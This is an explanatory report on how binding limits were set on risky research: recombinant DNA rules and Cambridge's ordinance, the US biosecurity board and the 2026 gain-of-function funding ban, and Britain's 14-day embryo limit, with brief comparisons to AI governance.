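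NIH appointed a special committee, which found that Cline had violated both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. NIH then withheld $162,283 in continued funding from a grant for his mouse research and put conditions on his other grants. Cline appealed, complaining about UCLA's delays and arguing that the recombinant genes had added no risk. The health department's Grant Appeals Board upheld the penalty in GAB Decision 340 (1982), holding that neither a faulty review process nor a claim after the fact that nobody had been in danger excused him. Cline also resigned as chair of his department, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to relevant research proposals.

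The penalty worked because Cline needed NIH's money and his university needed its goodwill. He had done the experiments abroad and paid for all but the early stages with other funds. A company scientist who did the same without federal support would not have broken any recombinant DNA rule.

### Why Congress did not extend the rules to industry

Zimmerman reports in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee memo, that in 1977 the White House, NIH, the relevant subcommittees and most scientists agreed that the guidelines should extend to private work. The main Senate bill, sponsored by Edward Kennedy, would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories. Six of its eleven members would have been non-biologists. The commission could have fined scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

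Zimmerman blames the failure on scientists who misunderstood administrative law and on the many amendments about procedure. Whether federal rules should override local ones was also a major dispute. Universities lobbied for a strong override, and environmental groups lobbied against it. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from the House bill after an amendment weakened the override.

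In early 1978 House members tried again with a simpler bill. It would have extended the guidelines to everyone for two years, allowed inspections and set a $5,000 civil penalty, mainly for companies. Fredrickson personally endorsed it as "the most promising solution yet proposed". Committees approved both this bill and Kennedy's, but neither reached the floor. A 1980 bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work also failed.

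Fading alarm seems to explain the bills' failure better than complexity does, since the simpler bills did no better. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that by the time the bills were advancing, several of the scientists who had first raised the concern had seen new evidence, decided that the research was safe, and were working to block the strictest provisions. The administration also chose not to use an existing public health law that allowed the health secretary to make enforceable rules against the spread of communicable disease. Zimmerman says that this would have worked legally, but that officials feared setting a precedent for regulating other activities.

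### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), imposed binding limits on private laboratories. In 1976 Harvard was planning a new laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and a local weekly published an exposé. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

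The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members. In a letter to the city council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. On a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would compete for the neutral votes. A board of scientists would hardly be neutral, since the city faced the question because scientists disagreed, and most of those who understood it had already taken sides. He therefore appointed residents from different walks of life. Unlike many later citizens' assemblies, the board was not chosen by lot.

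The eight residents on the Cambridge review board sat with the city's health commissioner. They included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Cambridge Day points out that none had done research in biology, but the doctor and the nurse knew a good deal about infection, so the board was less of a lay panel than its reputation suggests. Its task was to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and request reports from Harvard and MIT, but it could only advise the commissioner.

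The board met twice a week for about four months and ran its hearings like a jury trial, with arguments from both sides. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The universities extended their pause in the meantime. In its report of 21 December 1976, the board unanimously concluded that the research could proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additions.

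George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the board's work in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Their praise is better evidence of the quality of that work than the unanimous vote, since Wald thought the board had educated itself well even though he had lost the argument.

On 7 February 1977 the council defeated Vellucci's proposal for a ban and passed an ordinance by nine votes to none, with Vellucci in favour. It incorporated the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered "all recombinant DNA experiments in the City", whoever paid for them. It made the NIH guidelines local law and added requirements of its own:

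- Every institution had to write a safety manual, train its staff and put at least one community representative on its own biohazards committee.
- Any P3 experiment had to use a strain of at least EK2.
- Institutions had to check whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers, as far as the technology allowed, and report unusual illnesses to the health commissioner.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every research proposal and visit laboratories.

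Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the commissioner could close the laboratory. The fine was small, since the money NIH withheld from Cline would have covered it for more than two years. But closure would have hurt any laboratory, including a commercial one with no grants to lose.

The ordinance also banned any experiment that needed more containment than P3 with EK2. Under NIH's ratings, that ruled out shotgun experiments with primate DNA in Cambridge, even in a P4 laboratory. If NIH later lowered its requirement for an experiment, the city's committee still had to approve the change locally. Cambridge's controls became law, and Johnson reports that several other states and localities adopted their own, although according to the National Library of Medicine's history, none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

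The board had recommended rules for research, and by 1980 companies were interested in manufacturing. McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that the council revived the board that November to study production using recombinant DNA.

### How the limits loosened

NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, after officials and scientists concluded that the rules were unnecessarily strict. The new version lifted the outright ban on the prohibited experiments, although several still needed approval. It also required NIH to publish any proposed change to the guidelines at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, after which the director would decide. Fourteen new members joined the committee, including six non-biologists. In July 1976, all but one of its fourteen members had come from science or medicine.

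NIH soon relaxed its guidelines. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for some experiments using K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12. Ten years after Asilomar, nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*.

The evidence for this was good. K-12 had proved poor at colonising the gut, and Alexander Rich of MIT estimated that researchers had done between 100,000 and a million experiments without anyone becoming even mildly ill. In 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found that the early fears had been largely ill-founded, though it didn't say the methods were free of risk. One weakness was that many of the early experiments took place under strict containment, so their safety record alone couldn't show whether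 the organisms were harmless or the precautions had worked. NIH answered that question by relaxing the rules in stages and continuing to see no harm.

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, proposed with Allan Campbell that the guidelines become a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee instead voted 17–3 in February 1982 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Scientists still held many of the seats, so the vote is evidence that they would not give up enforcement at the first opportunity.

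The committee lost its central role partly because other agencies had stronger powers. Those agencies already had statutory authority to regulate drugs, pesticides and crops made with recombinant DNA, and by the mid-1980s some companies were going directly to them. The committee took on gene therapy instead. In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing it because the Food and Drug Administration already reviewed gene therapy trials. After objections, he kept a smaller committee to discuss novel cases. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials and replaced the committee with one that advises on emerging biotechnologies more generally. Following the guidelines remains a condition of NIH funding, while later federal rules deal separately with research on dangerous viruses.

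### Criticism of Asilomar, and its use as a model for AI

Scientists were still divided about Asilomar ten years later. Rich said many people outside science saw it as statesmanship, while many scientists thought they had overreacted to imaginary risks. The second view relies heavily on hindsight. In 1975 nobody knew how well laboratory bacteria survived outside, and a seven-month pause on a few experiments was a small sacrifice to start finding out.

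*Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts Kennedy's more serious criticism, that the participants were making public policy and "making it in private". The organisers had invited 16 reporters, but on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. The people deciding which experiments were safe enough also wanted to do them. They still kept some experiments off limits, and NIH then tightened the rules further. But people living near a laboratory had no say until Cambridge gave them one.

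The agenda was narrow as well. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a session on the political and social implications of genetic engineering at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where Berg and about eighty others discussed the field's hazards and prospects until midnight. But the 1975 statement dealt mainly with keeping organisms inside the laboratory. It mentioned that industrial use might cause serious problems later, but made no plan for them. In June 1980 leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations in the United States complained to President Carter that no government body was adequately addressing the ethical questions. Cline treated his patients a month later. NIH's committee developed a national review of gene therapy only after that, including a list of more than one hundred questions for researchers.

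AI researchers have borrowed Asilomar's name and method. In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers met there to discuss the field's long-term future, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there that produced 23 principles for beneficial AI. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The institute quoted these principles in its 2023 letter calling for a pause, but no body like NIH enforced them. A meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 marked the anniversary of the original conference with a much wider agenda, which included biological weapons, AI in biology and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory. It produced appeals to researchers and governments but also had no power to enforce them.

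The comparison with AI is weakest on funding and commercial competition. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so a condition on its grants covered most of the field. A similar condition would not cover most frontier AI companies, just as NIH's did not cover private biotechnology firms in 1976. Competition would also make a pause harder to maintain. Berg's colleagues gave up a few experiments before there was anything to sell, whereas an AI company that stopped training would fall behind rivals with products already on the market.

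Another difference is that rules for AI may have to become stricter as models become more capable. Apart from the new review of gene therapy, nearly every major change to the recombinant DNA guidelines after 1976 loosened them, which suited the people they bound. This history therefore offers little evidence that a panel could tighten limits against the wishes of the people doing the work. Cambridge did, however, regulate private recombinant DNA work without waiting for Congress, using an ordinary local ordinance. Its inspectors worked for the city, whereas AI developers in Illinois will choose their own auditors.

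## Dangerous virus research: a US biosecurity board without a veto

Research on viruses that already make people ill risks a laboratory escape, and someone could also use a published result to make a weapon. Officials use the term "dual-use research" for legitimate research that could be misused in this second way. Some of it is gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, usually to predict how it might evolve or to prepare vaccines.

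The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which first met in 2005, is the American panel for these questions. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Charter, National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, it advises the health secretary, the director of NIH and the heads of all federal agencies that conduct or support life-science research. Under the law that establishes the board, reproduced in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 283r*, the secretary appoints voting members with expertise in fields such as biology, ethics and national security. The board can have up to 25 voting members, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, as well as nonvoting officials from departments such as Defense and State.

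The board is a statutory body, but it can only give advice. It can't stop an experiment, refuse a grant or block a paper. NIH puts the board's operating costs at $147,127 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time.

### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 the board reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu that had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had each produced a form that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. NIH had paid for both studies, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

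In December the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that the board feared someone could use the full methods to endanger public health. The board also worried about an accidental release. *The NSABB Recommendations*, a commentary on the decision, says that the board had heard from experts in influenza and public health and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits.

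The board reported to NIH, which decided whether to forward the recommendations to the journals. The journals had no legal duty to follow them. Withholding the details would also have required a way to share them with the scientists and health officials who needed them. American and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information were one obstacle, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. In February 2012 the World Health Organization advised publishing both papers in full.

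On 29 and 30 March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority reasoned that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It also cited new evidence that the results could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and argued that countries need to share information freely to cooperate against pandemics. Kawaoka thought the board had come to better understand the work's public-health value, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

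The health secretary accepted the advice in April, and both papers were published by the end of June. The strongest legal constraint on either paper was a Dutch export licence, which Fouchier needed before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. The Netherlands government granted it.

The board may well have been right to change its mind, since the manuscripts and the evidence had both changed. Its bigger problem was that NIH had already paid for the experiments and the researchers had already done them, so it could advise only on what to publish. The researchers did more than the board to limit the work itself when they voluntarily halted this line of research in January 2012, though they resumed it a year later (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

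### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

After the dispute, the government began checking research for risks before funding it. A policy dated 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's meeting, required agencies to check the research they funded on fifteen pathogens and toxins for dual-use risks. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

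The pause lasted just over three years. The board met six times in its first nineteen months and recommended an extra review, before funding, for the riskiest proposals. When NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, the health department added such a review (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). In its first five years, the department's review committee considered three projects and rejected none.

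In early 2023 the board concluded that the 2017 framework was too narrow. It recommended federal review of any experiment that could reasonably be expected to turn any pathogen into a pandemic threat, and an end to the blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. The White House adopted much of this in May 2024, though its policy was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). So the board's advice shaped two sets of rules, both times after the White House had asked for it.

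The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

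The policy that finally appeared in July (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and recreating an extinct one. Research that might meet this definition goes to a new independent review body, which checks whether it does. In the terms used earlier, this is a compulsory review, but the body only makes a recommendation and the funding agency decides.

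The 2026 policy gives the old board no role. NIH's page on the board lists five voting members and no meeting after November 2024, so the board seems to have had little or no public part in writing the new rules. Its latest listed assignment was to study how AI models and other computational tools could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and how to reduce that risk. The policy leaves such work mostly unrestricted. It prohibits purely computational research only if a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" takes part, and it calls for an interagency group to monitor the field.

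In late 2026, the ban on funding exists, but the process for deciding what it covers is unfinished. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. About a week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed none from NIH, and research that NIH had flagged in 2025 remained on hold. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

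### Which experiments count

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier federal policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one is based on what the research could lead to. A list is easy to apply but misses whatever isn't on it, and the 2012 list contained no coronavirus. A test based on consequences can cover a virus that nobody has discovered yet, but someone has to predict those consequences.

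Tuberculosis shows how hard that is. About half of the 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. If a tuberculosis project might produce one of the seven outcomes, whether the government may fund it depends on whether the result could, to use one of the policy's examples, cause a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. One reviewer could reasonably say that it never would, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, and another that it might in a poor district with few doctors, a wider disagreement than the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA usually allowed.

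The policy's wording adds to the difficulty. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh the potential benefit for vaccines and treatments against the harm, so what looks like a flat ban contains a balancing test. The policy also permits "potential" dangerous research after review if the researcher follows a risk mitigation plan, but it defines that plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. Agencies will presumably have to resolve these problems in their guidance.

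Microbiologists object to the policy's effect on research as well as its wording. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) argues that the broad categories would shut down research the country needs to face infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease. Some of the paused projects involved antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen, which supports at least the complaint that NIH's pause was too broad.

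ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the 2026 policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for years that the controls were too weak, says agencies could apply it in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). He gave the 2024 policy an A minus for being clearer and more specific than what came before, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), and he cautiously supported the 2025 order.

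Supporters of strict rules still have a strong case against the old system, which reviewed three projects in five years and rejected none. It was probably missing something, or else it deterred applicants without leaving any trace. That justifies a broader test, but not one that delays tuberculosis research for more than a year while officials write the instructions.

### Researchers who report on themselves

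Most of these rules depend on scientists recognising that their own work falls under them. In 2022 NIH rebuked Boston University for not seeking permission before an experiment in which its researchers altered the virus that causes COVID-19. The altered strain was less lethal in mice than the original, and the press had exaggerated the danger, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The university said it had not needed NIH's approval. Officials asked whether approval was needed only after the experiment was over and its results were public.

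In June 2025 NIH again relied on its grantees when its *Implementation Update* (2025) told them to identify any of their own projects that met the new definition. They had less than two weeks to reply, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Scientists risked losing a project's funding if they reported it, and risked a penalty for not reporting it only if someone noticed.

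The 2026 policy is meant to change that calculation. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition, and an official at their institution must certify the application. Each year the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a proposal does not meet the definition. Violators can lose their current funding at once and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant agreements must also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages for fraud. These penalties are harsher than the one NIH imposed on Martin Cline in the early 1980s.

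However, the audit has a maximum but no minimum, so the review body could check nothing and still comply. The policy can punish researchers who lie, but also those who fail to recognise that their work has become dangerous. Because the definition is vague and the penalty is a five-year exclusion, a cautious university will probably report too much or avoid the subject, which is the chilling effect that Gronvall describes.

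Officials don't necessarily do better when they make the judgment themselves. During the 2014 pause, a committee of NIH scientists reviewed a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes emails the group obtained. They indicate that members discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny and then let it through. The group is a committed critic of such research, and its reading of the emails is harsh. But the committee was informal and sat inside the agency that pays for the work, so it provided little outside oversight.

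### Private and foreign money

All the American rules described here are conditions of federal funding. The first footnote of the 2026 policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would require further legislation. The policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and says that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for it.

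Even at a university that takes federal money, the ban applies only to federally funded projects. The university must look for dangerous research with other funding and report it every year to its main federal funder, but the policy only encourages the university to stop that research. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines went further and eventually bound research with other funding too.

Senator Rand Paul has introduced several bills to create an independent agency that would review risky projects before any federal department funded them. The agency would be harder for a president to abolish than one created by White House policy. But according to the Washington Examiner, it would review only projects that seek federal funding, so it would place no new limits on companies spending their own money.

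The United States has leverage over research abroad only when it funds the work. The government could consider withholding details of Fouchier's work in Rotterdam because NIH had funded it. The 2026 policy bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern and requires an assessment of safety oversight at laboratories in other countries. This keeps American money out of badly run laboratories but doesn't stop them from doing the same experiments with other funding, and NIH would then have no right to ask for their records.

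### Mirror bacteria

The experts in the bird flu dispute argued about finished work. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* tried to get agreement much earlier. They warned against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to control them. Nobody could make one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. Some of them had previously worked towards making mirror bacteria.

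Nineteen months later the United States adopted part of their advice. The 2026 policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. This part of the definition is easier to apply than the rest, because biologists can identify a proposed mirror organism without predicting whether it would cause an epidemic. Agreement was also easier to reach because nobody yet had a working organism, a product or a large research programme to give up.

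It was still not unanimous, and scientists continue to disagree about a ban. Like the rest of the policy, the American rule lets privately funded laboratories legally do the work. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against the work, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

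## Embryo research: how a committee's 14-day limit became British law

The American rules on dangerous viruses apply only to people who take federal money, but Britain limits research on human embryos through criminal law, which covers private clinics as well as universities. Under a 1990 act, it is a crime to keep a human embryo developing in a laboratory for more than 14 days, a limit that came from a committee with no power to enforce it.

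### The Warnock Committee

In July 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF could leave doctors with live embryos that would never enter a womb, and no law covered them. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend what the law should be.

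The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) lists sixteen members, six of them doctors. The others included lawyers, social workers and a professor of theology. Only Anne McLaren, who directed a research unit on mammalian development, studied embryos for a living. The members came from many religious traditions, and most had no career interest in the research. They received 695 letters and submissions from the public. The committee was therefore something between an expert panel and a deliberative body.

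The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo. It declined to say when a human person begins, because it thought the answer depended on moral judgment as well as fact. Most members concluded that the law should protect embryos, though less than it protects children, and should allow research only under licence and only where nothing else would serve the purpose.

They then needed a time limit. Embryos develop continuously, and the committee found no single stage after which an embryo should not be kept alive. It still wanted a precise limit "in order to allay public anxiety", and witnesses had suggested several.

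| Suggested limit | Days after fertilisation | Supporters or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start of implantation in the womb | About 6 | Some groups that gave evidence |
| End of implantation | 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| A fixed number of days | 14 | British Medical Association |
| First neural development | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
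| Neural tube begins to close | 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | People who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a build-up of cells that appears at about day 15. An embryo sometimes forms two streaks, and this is the last point at which identical twins can arise, so the committee treated the streak as the start of an individual's development. BioNews' *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* reasonably calls this rationale odd, since no embryo in a research laboratory will become an individual. Fourteen was also the middle of the five suggestions, which may have influenced the choice as much as the biology did.

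The committee's sixteen members agreed much more about enforcement than about what research to allow. Seven dissented on research. Three of them opposed all experiments on embryos, because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then destroy it. They also predicted that scientists would gradually weaken any time limit, and noted that some people were already asking for more than 14 days. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, but opposed creating embryos for research. The committee therefore endorsed creating them by only nine to seven. But even the three who opposed all research wanted a statutory licensing body, and criminal penalties for handling embryos without its permission.

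### Six years in Parliament

Warnock's committee considered the licensing body by far its most urgent recommendation, since the others could have no practical effect without it. Parliament took six years to create one. In 1985 Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in its first main Commons vote, but it ran out of parliamentary time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority that year, but it had no legal powers.

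When the government finally introduced its own bill, it offered Parliament two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence. Members voted according to conscience instead of party instructions, and in April 1990 the Commons chose licensed research by nearly two to one. The delay had given researchers time to organise and explain what the work was for. Parliament's decision to reject a ban also gave the limit an authority that a divided committee couldn't have given it.

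A US federal report proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock's, but the United States never wrote it into law, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*. The two countries had much the same finding and the same limit, but only Britain made the limit legally binding. American scientists still use it as a guide.

### Licences, inspections and prison

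The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* prohibits creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence. No licence can authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the Act presumes has happened by the end of 14 days. The 14 days start on the day the laboratory mixes the egg and sperm, and exclude any time the embryo is frozen.

If a researcher mixes eggs and sperm on 1 March, the limit expires at the end of 14 March. If she freezes the embryo for five days, she has until the end of 19 March. If the primitive streak appears early, on 13 March, she has to stop then. The committee had proposed 14 days after fertilisation, so the statutory limit is about a day stricter.

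The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which LaTourelle, in *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*, describes as the first body of its kind in the world. Unlike the American biosecurity board, the HFEA decides whether research may start. Each research licence covers one project at stated premises under a named supervisor. The supervisor must by law ensure that staff, equipment and methods are suitable and that everyone follows the licence.

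A committee of HFEA members decides on each licence, and at least one of them must have no licensed work of their own. Before considering an application for a new activity or new premises, the committee normally has to send an inspector. It then arranges an inspection every year unless it judges one unnecessary. HFEA staff may enter the premises at any reasonable time, read the records and watch the work.

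A committee that suspects it has grounds to revoke a licence can suspend it immediately for up to three months, and can renew the suspension. An applicant who is refused a licence, or a supervisor who loses one, can have the case reheard by at least five HFEA members who took no part in the first decision, and can then go to court on a point of law.

The criminal penalties depend on whether a licence could have made the conduct legal. Keeping an embryo without a licence is punishable by up to two years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years, a fine or both for conduct that no licence can authorise, such as keeping an embryo past the limit. The HFEA cannot make exceptions to the 14-day limit because it cannot license anyone to exceed it.

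The regulator is less well equipped for smaller offences. HFEA's *Legislative reform advisory group regulatory reform licensing* (2022), a discussion paper, says that its formal sanctions are suspending, revoking or varying a licence, and that a committee can consider the milder ones only when it has, or suspects, grounds for revocation. HFEA can't impose fines. Its *Modernising fertility law* says that many other British regulators have wider and more effective powers. The threat of closure and prison is probably enough to deter a laboratory from keeping embryos past day 14, but these penalties are poorly suited to poor record-keeping. The Illinois law on AI audits has the opposite weakness, because its fines are too small to worry the largest companies.

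### Why the number lasted

Warnock later admitted that a different number would have been possible. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as defending 14 days because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can check a date in a laboratory log without taking a view on what an embryo is worth. Reviewers of virus research under the 2026 American policy don't have an equally simple check.

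Parliament's control over the 14-day limit also mattered. Scientists who wanted a longer limit couldn't get one by persuading the regulator or filling a committee with sympathetic colleagues; they needed a majority of elected politicians. This makes the limit slow to revise, but it also gives the public a reason to trust it.

For most of its history, though, the limit barely restricted researchers. Greely (2022) points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that for decades no one could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, suspects that the rule was only a "pragmatic symbol" of what the public would accept, never a moral constraint. She is right that researchers' compliance proves very little when they could not have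 broken the limit.

That changed in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos developing for 12 or 13 days. BioNews' *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* reports that commentators immediately asked whether research should go further. Laboratories now destroy embryos at the limit because the law requires it, not because the technique fails, according to *Key Messages*, a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body.

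The years since 2016 are therefore a better test of the limit than the first quarter-century, and Parliament has not changed it. The test is still fairly easy, because the limit holds back a small number of researchers, most of whom aren't developing a product that depends on growing embryos past 14 days.

### The pressure to move it

The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day rule in 2021. Its guidelines have no legal force in Britain, and they recommended meaningful public engagement before any change in regulation, as the law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes.

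In November 2024 the HFEA's board decided to recommend extending the legal limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The HFEA's chief executive acknowledged that some opponents reject all embryo research, while others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for more time. The second group has a reasonable point, since researchers have been able to study the full 14 days for only about a decade.

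According to Marsden (2026), in *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research*, the recommendation prompted an 18-month review by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. On 8 December 2026 the council published *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule on human embryo research*, which proposes an upper limit of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would approve, monitor and enforce as a condition of the licence. Parliament would still set the maximum, and the HFEA could set a lower limit case by case.

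According to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, the working group consulted 110 members of the public and considered options ranging from a total ban to no statutory limit. It also considered a limit of 56 days, the usual boundary between embryo and fetus, but found less public support for it. The group's chair, Sarah Devaney, said having a limit had contributed enormously to public trust.

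A 30-day limit would let researchers watch the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finish closing. Many birth defects arise in this period, and scientists can obtain donated tissue from miscarriages and terminations only from about day 28. One limit suggested in 1984 was the point when the tube starts to close, for fear that an embryo might feel pain after that. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell biologist at the Francis Crick Institute who supports the extension, says that a 30-day embryo is still a long way from feeling anything. If he is right, the 1984 suggestion was too cautious about pain, but some people object to the research for other reasons.

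The Christian Institute, a campaign group, called the push for an extension a moral outrage. Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, accepts that longer experiments would probably produce many discoveries, but denies that this justifies removing an ethical boundary. He points out that the law would not let a scientist destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain, even if the person agreed and medicine would certainly learn from it. Smajdor objects that the public supported an extension because of its promised benefits, and that the promises came from the scientists who stand to gain most. This is a real weakness in this kind of consultation, because hardly anyone else knows enough to estimate the benefits.

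In December 2026 the legal limit is still 14 days. HFEA (2026) stated in its annual report that legislative reform did not progress in 2025–26. According to HFEA board papers from July, the two bills its chief executive picked out from the government's latest programme concern the health service and regulators generally. The limit has come under pressure, as the three dissenters of 1984 predicted, but the change in the law they expected has not happened so far.

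### Embryo models

Scientists can now grow embryo models, which are structures made from stem cells that resemble early embryos, without fertilising an egg. But the 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and also covered eggs in the process of fertilisation.

Cloning had already exposed this weakness. To make a cloned embryo, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg, so again there is no fertilisation. In 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the Act didn't cover such embryos. Parliament hurriedly banned placing them in a woman, and higher courts then overturned the ruling. In 2008 Parliament removed the reference to completed fertilisation, and the amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* refers to a live human embryo. British regulators and researchers generally regard embryo models as imitations of embryos, so they treat the models as outside that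 definition too.

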